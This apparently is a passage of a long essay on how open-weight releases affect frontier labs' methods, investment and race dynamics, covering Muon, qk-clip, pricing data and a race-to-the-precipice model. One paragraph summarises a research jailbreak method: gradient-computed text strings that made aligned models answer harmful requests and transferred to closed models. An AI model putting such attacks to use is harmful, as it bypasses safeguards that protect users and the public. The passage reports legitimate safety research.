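Moonshot AI's contribution concerns the optimizer, the rule that turns each batch of training text into changes to the weights. For nearly a decade, most developers used Adam or its variant AdamW, both of which adjust the step size for each weight separately. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, treats a whole matrix of weights at once. It keeps a running average of recent changes, which can be broken down into separate directions of different strengths. Muon then sets all the strengths to about 1, so the model also learns from weak directions that a few strong ones would otherwise outweigh.

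Estimates of the saving vary widely:

- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the claim that Muon reaches the same loss with about half the computing.
- *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needs 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW.
- *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimizers on two small language models and two image models. Muon won every comparison on equal amounts of data. On the language models, however, AdamW was ahead for the same training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of it.

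That overhead is probably much smaller in a large training run, where each step processes far more text. Muon was also harder to tune, and its results suffered more than AdamW's when the experimenters could try only one randomly chosen setting. The 10 to 15% figure seems a safer estimate than the twofold one, though developers with very large runs may do better than either small-scale comparison implies.

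Muon had another problem at scale. The scores that a model gets by comparing queries with keys sometimes grew out of control, which could ruin a training run. Moonshot AI's fix, qk-clip, checks the largest score after each step. If it exceeds a threshold t, the fix multiplies the weights that produce queries and keys so that all the scores shrink by the factor

η = t / (largest score)

Suppose the threshold is 100 and the largest score is 400. Then η is 0.25, and halving both the query weights and the key weights brings the score down to 100. The launch page on Kimi's site gives the general formula, which can also divide the correction unevenly between queries and keys. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reading notes, adds that the fix applies to each head separately and was no longer needed later in training, as the scores settled down. Moonshot AI calls Muon with this fix MuonClip, and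 used it to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss.

Z.ai has since used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek has used it for DeepSeek-V4, according to the *Hitchhiker's Guide*. This is evidence that Muon spread, but not that qk-clip did. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026) argue in *Musec* that clipping attention scores or weights requires architecture-specific changes and doesn't address instability in every part of a model. They propose limiting only the strongest directions in Muon's update, which would make such clipping unnecessary.

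### What closed labs have said

The developers known to have adopted these methods all publish open-weight models, but that may only mean that such developers are more willing to say what they use. Closed labs rarely describe their training, so most of the evidence about them comes from remarks by senior staff.

The most informative comments from a closed lab on DeepSeek's methods are in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published in January 2025, shortly after R1 came out. He credited DeepSeek with real engineering innovations, including in how it handles the KV cache, but thought the savings roughly matched the rate at which the whole industry was cutting costs. Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* quotes his estimate that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older, at "a good deal less cost". He expected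 American companies to reach similar savings soon without copying DeepSeek.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei wrote that American and Chinese labs would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency innovations to models costing billions of dollars, to the extent that American labs had not already discovered them. He expected the labs to use the savings to build better models rather than to cut their budgets. This is almost exactly how shared methods should work under the acceleration view. But he did not say which of the innovations, if any, were new to Anthropic.

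After DeepSeek released R1, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas OpenAI used on the way to o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had released an early version of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, so it can't have got the basic idea of training a model to reason at length from R1's paper. The paper could still have helped OpenAI with details, or helped closed labs that were further behind on reasoning.

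Both men had reasons to play down DeepSeek's contribution. Their companies need investors to believe that their research is ahead, and Amodei was arguing for export controls that would look less useful if Chinese labs were inventing what American ones needed. A reader of the LessWrong post *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls* wondered whether Amodei was deliberately saying little about R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The reader asked whether this was already obvious to the big labs, a question nobody outside them could answer.

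### How likely independent discovery is

Closed labs could plausibly have discovered any of these methods independently, because so much of the groundwork was public. Any lab that used PPO knew that the value model took a lot of memory and compute. In February 2024, the same month as *DeepSeekMath*, researchers at the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Back to Basics*, which also does without the value model and compares several answers to the same question. Since two groups published such similar ideas within weeks, a third may well have had a similar idea and kept it private.

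Closed labs also learn from each other through informal conversation. Lambert says it is accepted in Silicon Valley that people chat with friends at other companies about the latest technical secrets. An American lab might therefore have heard about a rival's technique before a Chinese developer published its own version. But informal talk conveys less detail than a paper with equations and code.

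Publishing a method that was already known can still be useful, because it may show that the method works at full scale. DeepSeek reported the first successful training of an extremely large model with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. Moonshot AI showed that Muon could be used to train a model on 15.5 trillion tokens. A closed lab that had considered Muon but worried about instability would have learned that the risk was manageable and could have skipped some of its own tests, though even the lab could easily overlook that help.

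One method like Muon could move the frontier forward by days or weeks. Suppose the invented lab Alder learns about Muon from a paper and then needs 10 to 15% fewer tokens. A 100-day training run would take 85 to 90 days, if each step takes no longer than before. If Alder would otherwise have found something equally good six months later, it saves that time only on runs it starts during those six months.

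Several methods together could matter more. Moonshot AI reported a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. The methods behind it would greatly help a lab that had none of them, but a closed lab might already have matched or surpassed Kimi K3, in which case the report would have helped little.

### The little that closed labs document

Closed labs rarely reveal how they use open research, but OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss documents the use of YaRN, a method for extending the length of text a model can handle. Bowen Peng and colleagues published YaRN in 2023, after developing and testing it on open-weight models, including Llama 2. It rescales how a model represents token positions, so that the model can handle longer texts after a little extra training. DeepSeek also used YaRN to extend the length DeepSeek-V3 could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, in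 two phases of only 1,000 steps each.

So at least one leading closed lab has used a technique that outsiders developed on another company's open weights. It is less clear whether the technique helped OpenAI's best models, because a company about to publish a model's design has a good reason to build it from public methods and keep its own secret. The same card describes grouped-query attention rather than latent attention, which DeepSeek had published more than a year earlier. OpenAI may not have needed latent attention, or it may have used something better in its closed models.

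Outsiders can't tell from a closed lab's products whether it uses a published method. If a closed model becomes cheaper or faster at handling long texts, the cause could be a copied attention design, a private one, better chips or a lower profit margin. Employees who know usually can't discuss it, and even they would have to guess how long their lab would have taken to find the method without the paper.

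Closed labs could provide better evidence by publishing the weights of models they have retired. Anyone could then see which attention design each model used and compare the model's date with those of the relevant papers. The weights wouldn't show which optimizer or reinforcement learning method the lab used, so evidence of those would have to come from internal documents or former staff.

### What weights add to a paper

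Methods can spread without weights. A competent engineer can implement GRPO from its formula. Three of the leading Chinese developers adopted Muon, which did not come from a large developer's model release. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K2 helped spread methods mainly through what came with the weights. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the company published code for MuonClip, but not its whole training pipeline or its data. If closed labs gained from these methods, they would probably have gained most of what they did even if publishing weights had been banned, as long as the developers had still published the papers.

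Weights make a paper's claims easier to check. Anyone with DeepSeek-V3 can measure how much memory its cache takes and how well it answers, but can't tell from the weights whether training went smoothly or what it cost. To test a training method, other people have to run it themselves. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggest its recipe can work without training on OpenAI's outputs. A closed lab that doubted the recipe could have learned this from the replications without paying for its own.

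Outsiders also need weights to study what happens inside a large model. Kimi Delta Attention, the other prominent method from Moonshot AI, is a good example. In place of a cache that grows with every token, each head keeps a fixed table of 128 × 128 numbers, as *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains. For each new token, the model fades the old contents of the table, looks up what the table predicts for the token's key, and corrects the prediction towards the token's actual value. With W for the table after fading, k for the key and v for the value, the update is

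W_new = W + β (v − W k) kᵀ

where β controls the size of the correction. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) identifies the method as a refinement of an earlier one, Gated DeltaNet, which fades the whole table at a single rate. Moonshot AI lets different parts fade at different rates, so the model can forget some things and keep others. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, the company claims that this makes Kimi K3 write up to 6.3 times faster in contexts of a million tokens.

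*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studied massive activations, internal numbers far larger than the rest, in models that, like Kimi K3, combine layers of this general kind with ordinary attention. It described spikes just before the ordinary attention layers and plateaus in between. To find out whether the pattern was general, the researchers examined 12 public models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

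This finding concerns capability, not safety. Very large internal numbers make it harder for developers to save memory by storing numbers less precisely, because one huge value leaves little precision for the others. A frontier lab that builds such a hybrid could use the result to decide which layers need more precision. But a lab can make the same measurements on its own models, so the research may save it only some work.

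Research on open weights has also produced safety findings that reached closed labs. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the weights of Vicuna, a model built on Meta's LLaMA, to compute strings of text that made it answer harmful requests. This meant calculating how each change of wording would affect the model's output, which requires access to the weights. Some of the same strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though much less often on Anthropic's. The researchers told the companies before publishing, so the closed labs knew of the finding. They could use it to train models that resist such attacks, but not to make models more capable.

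## Whether free near-frontier models raise or lower investment in the frontier

A lab that has found a cheaper way to train its next model still has to decide whether to build it. For a company, that depends on how much more it expects to earn from the new model than from the one it already sells. Strong free models can reduce earnings from both. The company then has less reason to invest if the new model would lose more earnings than the old one, and more reason if it would lose less.

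### What an upgrade earns

Jessica Taylor's 2024 argument that open models weaken the race comes from a short calculation. Write f(x) for what a model that cost x to train is worth to one customer per day. If the best open model cost x and a closed lab's model cost a larger amount y, a customer will pay at most f(y) − f(x) per day for the closed one. With n identical customers, the lab's revenue over m days is

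n m (f(y) − f(x))

A better open model lowers this revenue. But suppose the lab already has its model and is considering a stronger one with training cost z. It then cares about the difference between two revenues:

gain = n m (f(z) − f(x)) − n m (f(y) − f(x)) = n m (f(z) − f(y))

The open model's value, f(x), lowers the old model's price and the new model's price by the same amount, so the gain from upgrading is unchanged as long as the open model stays the same.

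Taylor's second result concerns an open model that the lab expects to improve. Suppose that after k days a new open model, with training cost x′, beats the lab's current model but not the upgrade. From then on nobody pays for the current model, and the upgrade sells for f(z) − f(x′) per day. So

gain = n k (f(z) − f(y)) + n (m − k) (f(z) − f(x′))

The new open model makes the second term smaller, because f(x′) is larger than f(y). This reduces the gain by n (m − k) (f(x′) − f(y)).

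Over 100 days, a hypothetical customer values the open model at $4 a day, the lab's current model at $5 and the upgrade at $6.

| What the lab expects | Revenue without the upgrade | Revenue with it | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open model stays at $4 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| The open model reaches $5.50 on day 50 | $50 | $125 | $75 |
| The open model reaches $5.50 on day 50, but buyers of the upgrade need it for tasks no open model can do | $50 | $200 | $150 |

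If the upgrade costs $90 to train, the lab builds it in the first and third cases but not in the second. The first result holds for any open model that stays below the lab's current one. If the open model stayed at $4.50, for example, the lab would earn $50 without the upgrade and $150 with it, still a gain of $100. The decision changes only if the lab expects the open model to overtake its current product.

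The third case drops Taylor's assumption that customers value every model on the same scale. Here the customer has work that only the upgrade can do, so after day 50 the upgrade keeps its margin of $2 a day, while the current model's margin falls from $1 to nothing. In the second case, the upgrade's margin falls too, from $2 to $0.50. The free model leaves the lab's incentive to invest unchanged if the upgrade's margin after day 50 is $1 a day, and strengthens it if the margin is higher.

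Dean Ball's prediction that free equivalents will deter investors resembles the second case. Stout's reply about customers who keep paying for frontier capability is closer to the third.

The free model never makes the lab richer, though. In the third case, upgrading looks more attractive only because the lab would now earn less without it. A company with no model to sell has no current revenue to lose, so a better open model only reduces what it could earn by building one. In the second case, such a company's expected revenue from building the $6 model falls by $75, from $200 to $125, while the established lab's gain from upgrading falls by only $25. Free models may therefore discourage new closed labs more than existing ones.

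### When competition spurs innovation

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found that competition can either encourage or discourage innovation. In the model, each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit before and after innovating.

Firms with equally good technology earn very little when they compete hard, so each has much to gain by getting ahead. More competition makes them do more research, which the paper calls the escape-competition effect. A firm that is behind earns nothing however strong competition is. More competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it does less research, which the paper calls the Schumpeterian effect. Together, the two effects can produce an inverted U, in which innovation first rises with competition and then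 falls.

Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 firms listed in London, from 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those cited often, and treated thinner profit margins as a sign of more competition. Innovation was highest where the average margin was about 5% of sales. Successful innovation can reduce competition, so they also looked at changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found the same shape.

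We can't tell from these results where AI labs are on the curve, because their accounts are hard to compare with those of British manufacturers and patents would miss most of what they discover. But the two effects can help us think about how different companies respond to an open release. Anthropic and OpenAI are close enough to each other to count as level firms, so losing the profits on their current models might push them to invest more. Companies further behind might invest less, because catching up has become less profitable.

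Investors seem to have feared the second effect when Kimi K3 came out. TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* (2026) reports that shares in Zhipu, the Chinese company behind Z.ai, fell 28% on the day of the launch, and shares in MiniMax fell 16%. Both companies also develop open-weight models, so K3 competed directly with what they sell. The falls don't show that either company cut its research, but a lower share price makes raising money for research more expensive.

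#### When rivals can copy

Open weights and published methods also make copying easier, which is a separate part of the model. A follower has some chance of catching up for free, at a rate h. Write π for a leader's profit and Δ for the strength of competition, which runs from 0.5 when level firms collude fully to 1 when they don't collude at all. The research effort of each level firm is

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

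Suppose π is 0.5 and Δ is 1. Without free copying, each level firm's effort is 1. If the copying rate h rises from 0 to 0.75, each firm's effort falls to 0.5, because any lead it wins won't last as long. This seems like a strong argument that open releases slow the frontier.

However, the paper's other formulas imply that with these numbers the frontier advances about a third faster. Free copying raises the share of time the firms are level from 17% to 46%, and in this model only level firms advance the frontier. A firm that is ahead does no research, because its rival would automatically copy its previous technology and stay one step behind.

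Leading AI labs clearly keep working even when no one has caught up with them. Copying takes months and costs money, and each lab has a closed rival not far behind. So there is little reason to expect the same speedup in AI. But the example shows that copying can weaken each firm's incentive and still speed up the industry. Taylor's model cannot capture this because it contains only one closed lab.

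### Costs, rivals and other motives

**Cheaper training.** Taylor's model leaves out savings from shared methods. In the second case, the open model reduced the gain from upgrading by $25. If methods published with it save the lab more than $25, the lab has more reason to upgrade than it had before the release. If the upgrade costs $90, a saving of just under 17% is enough to break even again. Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens in one comparison, which would not quite be enough, but Muon and a few similar methods together might be, if the lab did not already have them.

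Suppose a second closed lab also sells a model worth $5, and the two labs undercut each other until neither profits from it. Upgrading to $6 then gains $100 over the 100 days, and the open model, worth $4, doesn't affect that gain. If the open model reaches $5.50 on day 50, the gain drops to $75, as in Taylor's model. The result changes in the third case, where an upgrade for tasks that nothing else can do gains $200 with or without the open release, because the current model was already earning nothing. If closed labs compete this hard, an open release gives them no further reason to escape competition, though it can still reduce the upgrade's profits.

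Closed labs don't compete very hard at present. Taylor suggests that differences between their models protect them from competition, since one model may be better at programming and another at something else. Each lab then has a small monopoly, and her economic model applies to it.

A lab acts on what it expects open models to do. In Taylor's model, if a lab's founder sees a 20% chance that the open model will reach $5.50 by day 50, the expected gain from an upgrade is $95, which exceeds its $90 cost, so the lab builds it. If the founder thinks the chance is 70%, the expected gain is only $82.50 and the lab doesn't build it. Founders are usually confident, so a lab can keep building after the profits have gone, but only while its investors share that confidence.

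Having the best model attracts researchers and publicity. If these benefits are worth $20 to the lab in the second case, its total gain is $95 and it builds the upgrade after all. A lab that expects the first very powerful AI to give its owner a lasting advantage will care even less about a few months of lower prices.

A lab might also be reluctant to push the frontier and choose to stay only slightly ahead of the best free model. A stronger free model would then make the lab less reluctant to advance. These motives don't refute Taylor's argument about profits, but they mean lower profits need not reduce investment.

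### What a free model costs to use

In Taylor's model, customers pay nothing for open-weight AI, but in practice they have to pay somebody to run it. At launch, Moonshot AI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.

Price per token can be misleading, since models need different numbers of tokens to do the same task. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, says K3 reportedly used so many more tokens than Sol that its price advantage disappeared. At these prices, K3 loses its advantage on output once it needs twice as many tokens as Sol. But Bochinski (2026), a software developer, reports in *The Kimi K3 Moment* that K3 and Claude used almost the same number of tokens on his ordinary programming work, with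 equally good results. K3 would then have cost him 30% as much as Claude's top model. Both accounts may be right, since Thompson was writing about Sol and Bochinski had tried K3 on only one kind of work.

Thompson argues that once several models can do a job equally well, profit depends on who can do it most cheaply. He imagines three suppliers that can each make ten units of the same product, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. Buyers want 25 units at $20, so all three sell at about $20. The first makes $100 in profit and the second $50. The third makes no profit, so it has no money to cover fixed costs such as research.

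He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to be in the first supplier's position. They serve enormous numbers of requests, their models need fewer tokens, and they have had months to cut the cost of each level of capability before anybody else reaches it. If he is right, a closed lab can match the price of a free model and still make money. Adding running costs c to Taylor's formula, the lab's profit per customer per day is

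f(y) − f(x) + c(x) − c(y)

In the second case, after day 50 the open model was worth $0.50 a day more than the lab's current one. If the open model costs $1 a day to run and the lab's costs $0.40, the lab still makes $0.10 a day. Lower running costs can therefore partly replace a lead in capability.

Labs don't publish what each model costs to run. Wing VC's *Kimi* (2026), an investor's analysis, estimates that closed labs keep more than 80% of their model revenue after paying to run the models, while companies that serve open models keep 40 to 45%. If those figures held for Sol and K3, a million tokens of output would cost OpenAI less than $6 to produce and would cost a company serving K3 at Moonshot AI's price between $8.25 and $9. That fits Thompson's argument, but the estimates are industry averages and could be far off for either model.

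Wing VC, however, concludes that if the labs' margins fell to those of open-model hosts, about $90 billion a year would move from the labs to the companies that supply and run computers by 2030. Thompson agrees that current prices are unusually high and attributes them to a shortage of computing power, which keeps Anthropic and OpenAI from serving everyone who wants their models.

This shortage weakens the effect of free models for now. Anthropic loses no revenue when a customer it has no capacity to serve switches to K3. Hosts of open models need the same scarce chips, so they can't undercut closed labs by much. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of launching K3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that in August DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices, the first such rise by an open-weight developer. Once chips are plentiful, free models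 could put much more pressure on closed labs' prices.

### Who gets used and who gets paid

At the end of 2025, open-weight models did not clearly threaten closed labs. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, had stayed at 22 to 25% over the previous year. Tunguz (2025) noted that closed labs had kept their pricing power although open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper. But by July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter by weekly tokens were Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

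The best record of both use and spending comes from Vercel, a company whose gateway passes requests from its customers' software to many models. Vercel published the figures up to July in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The later figures appear in Vaughan-Nichols (2026), *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

| Reported for | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
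|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% | Vaughan-Nichols |
| Index of October 2026 | Over 70% | Not given | heise online |

In August, open-weight models processed most of the tokens but accounted for about one dollar in seven spent. Tokens from other models cost nearly eight times as much on average. This suggests that many customers used open models for cheap, high-volume work and kept paying closed labs for the rest.

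Vercel says its customers first decide how capable a model the task needs, then choose by price among models at that level, so DeepSeek's cheapest model and Claude Opus hardly compete. In programming, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending.

Moonshot AI's K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were the first open-weight models to take a noticeable amount of better-paid work. They accounted for almost all of July's growth in spending on open-weight models, and their price per token was more than eleven times DeepSeek's. Moonshot AI still had only 2.3% of total spending, and most of the share that closed labs lost came from Google.

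Anthropic's position improved in some ways during the month of K3's launch. It received 65% of spending with 30% of tokens, and its average price rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of all other labs. The rise is weak evidence about K3, because Fable 5 also returned to sale on 1 July after an export-control suspension. But it fits the third case better than the second. Customers quickly started buying the most expensive model, and nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. Fortune (2026) reported a similar pattern on OpenRouter in August, with Anthropic receiving about half of all spending for 12% of tokens.

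Revenue can also grow while market share falls. Total spending on Vercel's gateway rose 37% in July, so even though the open-weight share more than doubled, spending on all the other models must have grown by about 30%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across all its customers, Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales extended over a year) had passed $65 billion by August.

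#### Customers who switch

How readily customers switch models affects how long a lab can charge more for an upgrade. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks. A lab therefore has only a short time to recover the cost of a new model, which should discourage investment. But a lab that keeps selling its old model loses customers just as fast, which should encourage investment. We can't tell from the half-life alone which effect is larger.

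Thompson thinks customers switch less readily than this suggests, because people tend to stay with the programming tool they start with, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, which gives companies that want to switch often a good reason to use it, so its customers are probably more willing than most to try an open model.

Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* also warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Vercel values each request at the developer's list price, so it misses discounts, and it counts only four open-weight developers. Data from Databricks, which sells data and AI software to large companies, also show open-weight use rising, but at a lower level. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens there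 rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Databricks counts only traffic to models it hosts.

Free models have spread very quickly, and closed labs' revenue has grown anyway. This is strong evidence against the prediction that free models would soon ruin the closed labs. It is less relevant to Taylor's argument, because she compares a lab's earnings with and without an upgrade, while these figures are total customer spending on all of a lab's models. Revenue could also have grown even faster without open competition. AI agents became much more useful in the same months, which raised demand for both open and closed models.

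### Data-centre spending

Companies kept building data centres after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a strong free model, in January 2025, which is some evidence that free models do not discourage investment. The model made many investors doubt that AI would need so many chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The week after Nvidia's fall, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to spend about $75 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, up from about $52 billion in 2024. By July it had raised the planned amount to $85 billion. Cloutier and colleagues note that investors' enthusiasm for AI spending also recovered quickly.

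K3 revived these doubts in July 2026. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, an essay from that month, reports the investor Gavin Baker's argument that competition would force OpenAI and Anthropic to sell tokens closer to cost, shifting more of the profit to hardware makers. Others went further and predicted less spending on data centres. The essay calls the stronger claims an overreaction, partly because K3 was slow and not much cheaper than its closed rivals. Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, likewise found that analysts expected demand for computing to keep rising.

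Stock markets fell in the week of K3's launch, and many commentators blamed the model. Dolphin Research's *Kimi K3 时刻* (2026), an analysis published by TMTPost, also mentions a rise in South Korean interest rates and investors selling to reduce their debts. K3's weights were not public yet, so even a precise measurement of K3's effect on the markets would not isolate the effect of openness.

Continued data-centre construction is poor evidence against the view that free models dampen frontier investment, because data centres also run finished models. If customers move from Claude to K3, somebody still needs chips to serve them. Baker's argument implies that hardware spending could stay high while the labs that train frontier models become less profitable. A fall in total hardware spending would be just as ambiguous, since it might only mean that new methods had made models cheaper to run.

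The labs' spending on training would be a better measure, particularly spending on models they would release a year or more later. Even that would be hard to interpret, because companies arrange sites, power and chips long in advance. Alphabet's plans for 2025 must have been largely complete before R1 appeared, and spending in the last months of 2026 mostly reflects decisions made before K3. Labs and investors who already expected strong open models had allowed for them in those decisions, so their plans would barely change when one arrived, even if free models had been reducing investment all along.

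## Whether open releases make labs and governments hurry

Within days, a lab can shorten its safety tests or bring a launch forward, while its investment plans take much longer to change. Open releases could therefore make developers hurry without visibly affecting spending. An early mathematical model of race dynamics suggests that the effect of an open release depends heavily on whom it helps.

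### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

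A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, spread evenly between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance at

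s = μ / (e n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that probably won't win has little to lose by taking risks.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader only has to consider the runner-up. Write Δ for the leader's advantage in capability. The leader then chooses

s = Δ / e

again up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop enough precautions to overtake. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

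| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk for three fully informed teams from 53% to 32%. Armstrong and his co-authors did not expect extra information to be so harmful. Contrary to the general pattern, adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to gamble.

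### What an open release changes in the race

An open release adds a team to the race only if it lets someone compete who otherwise could not. Open-weight teacher models helped Thinking Machines fine-tune its model, but the company still had to pay for pre-training. Open releases therefore probably increase both the number of developers with a real chance of leading and the risk slightly.

The effect on closeness is less obvious. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0, everyone knows this, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3. Now the weakest lab publishes its weights, and a fourth lab uses them to rise from 0.4 to 1.0. The leader is still 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, so it has no reason to become less careful. If the runner-up had learned enough from the release to rise to 1.6, the leader's safety level would have fallen to 0.2. If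 the leader had also gained 0.1 from the release, its lead and its safety level would both have stayed at 0.3.

Kimi K3 started out behind both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so Anthropic's closest rival was OpenAI. Under this theoretical model, publishing K3's weights would have made Anthropic less careful mainly if OpenAI learned more from them than Anthropic did. The case is different if the open-weight developer is itself in second place, but then a closed version of its model would be just as close behind the leader.

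Unlike a single release, many open releases over several years could lower μ by making all developers more alike in capability. A lower μ raises the risk in every version of the model. Bostrom later described a similar worry, that openness leaves developers differing only in chips and data.

Open releases also give rivals information. Anyone can measure how good a closed model is by buying access to it, but open weights and any technical report also give rivals a better idea of how hard the model would be to match. On average this information makes the race riskier, but a leader might also learn that a follower is further behind than it feared.

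Openness may also reduce enmity between teams, as Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust. There is little sign of this between the United States and China, where the strongest open releases have led to accusations of theft.

The model has one race and one prize, whereas labs release new models every few weeks and can win back lost customers. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down. Amodei (2026) disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that after a few of them told the companies they had turned down, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He accepts that commercial competition pushes the other way, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If he is right, some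 precautions raise a team's score, and a leader wouldn't drop those because a follower was close.

### How closed labs reacted to R1 and K3

The model can't measure how strong these effects are, so it helps to look at what closed labs did after the two open releases that alarmed people most. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July.

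| Date | Reaction | Had the lab planned it already? | Would a closed rival have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises to bring some releases forward | No | Probably |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini at a lower price than its predecessor | The release yes, the price perhaps not | Probably |
| February 2025 | OpenAI shows users more of o3-mini's reasoning | Unclear | Yes, if the rival showed its reasoning |
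| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss | OpenAI announced it in March, after R1 | Probably not |
| 25–26 July 2026 | Google and OpenAI sign the letter defending open weights | No | No |
| 1 December 2026 | Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo | Unclear | Probably not |

#### DeepSeek-R1

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the clearest statement from a closed lab that an open-weight model would make it hurry. By 27 January, DeepSeek's free app had topped Apple's American download chart and Nvidia's shares were falling sharply. Altman wrote on X that DeepSeek's R1 was impressive, that it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

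But OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, almost exactly on schedule. OpenAI had said in December 2024 that the model would come out around the end of January, and Altman confirmed on 17 January, three days before R1 was released, that it was a couple of weeks away. OpenAI may have brought later models forward, but it had not published dates for them, so outsiders can't check.

OpenAI charged 63% less for o3-mini than for o1-mini, and let free ChatGPT users try it. R1 could have influenced both decisions, but prices for a given level of capability were already falling quickly, and OpenAI still charged about twice as much per token for o3-mini as DeepSeek did for R1.

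A closed R1 with the same free app and low price would probably have provoked most of this. Altman wrote about a new competitor, not about weights. The main exception is gpt-oss, because a closed rival seems unlikely to have led OpenAI to publish weights. On 31 January, while answering questions on Reddit, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. The company announced an open-weight model two months later.

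However, OpenAI did not rush gpt-oss. It postponed the release twice, the second time to run more safety tests, and the models were weaker than GPT-5. So gpt-oss, the reaction most clearly caused by open releases, gave more people access to an existing level of capability but did not advance the frontier.

Closed models have caused at least as much alarm. In December 2025, according to several news reports, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3, whose weights are private. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. Fidji Simo, then head of its applications business, said the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week. The evidence that OpenAI hurried is about as strong here as it is for R1, and openness was not the cause.

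#### Kimi K3

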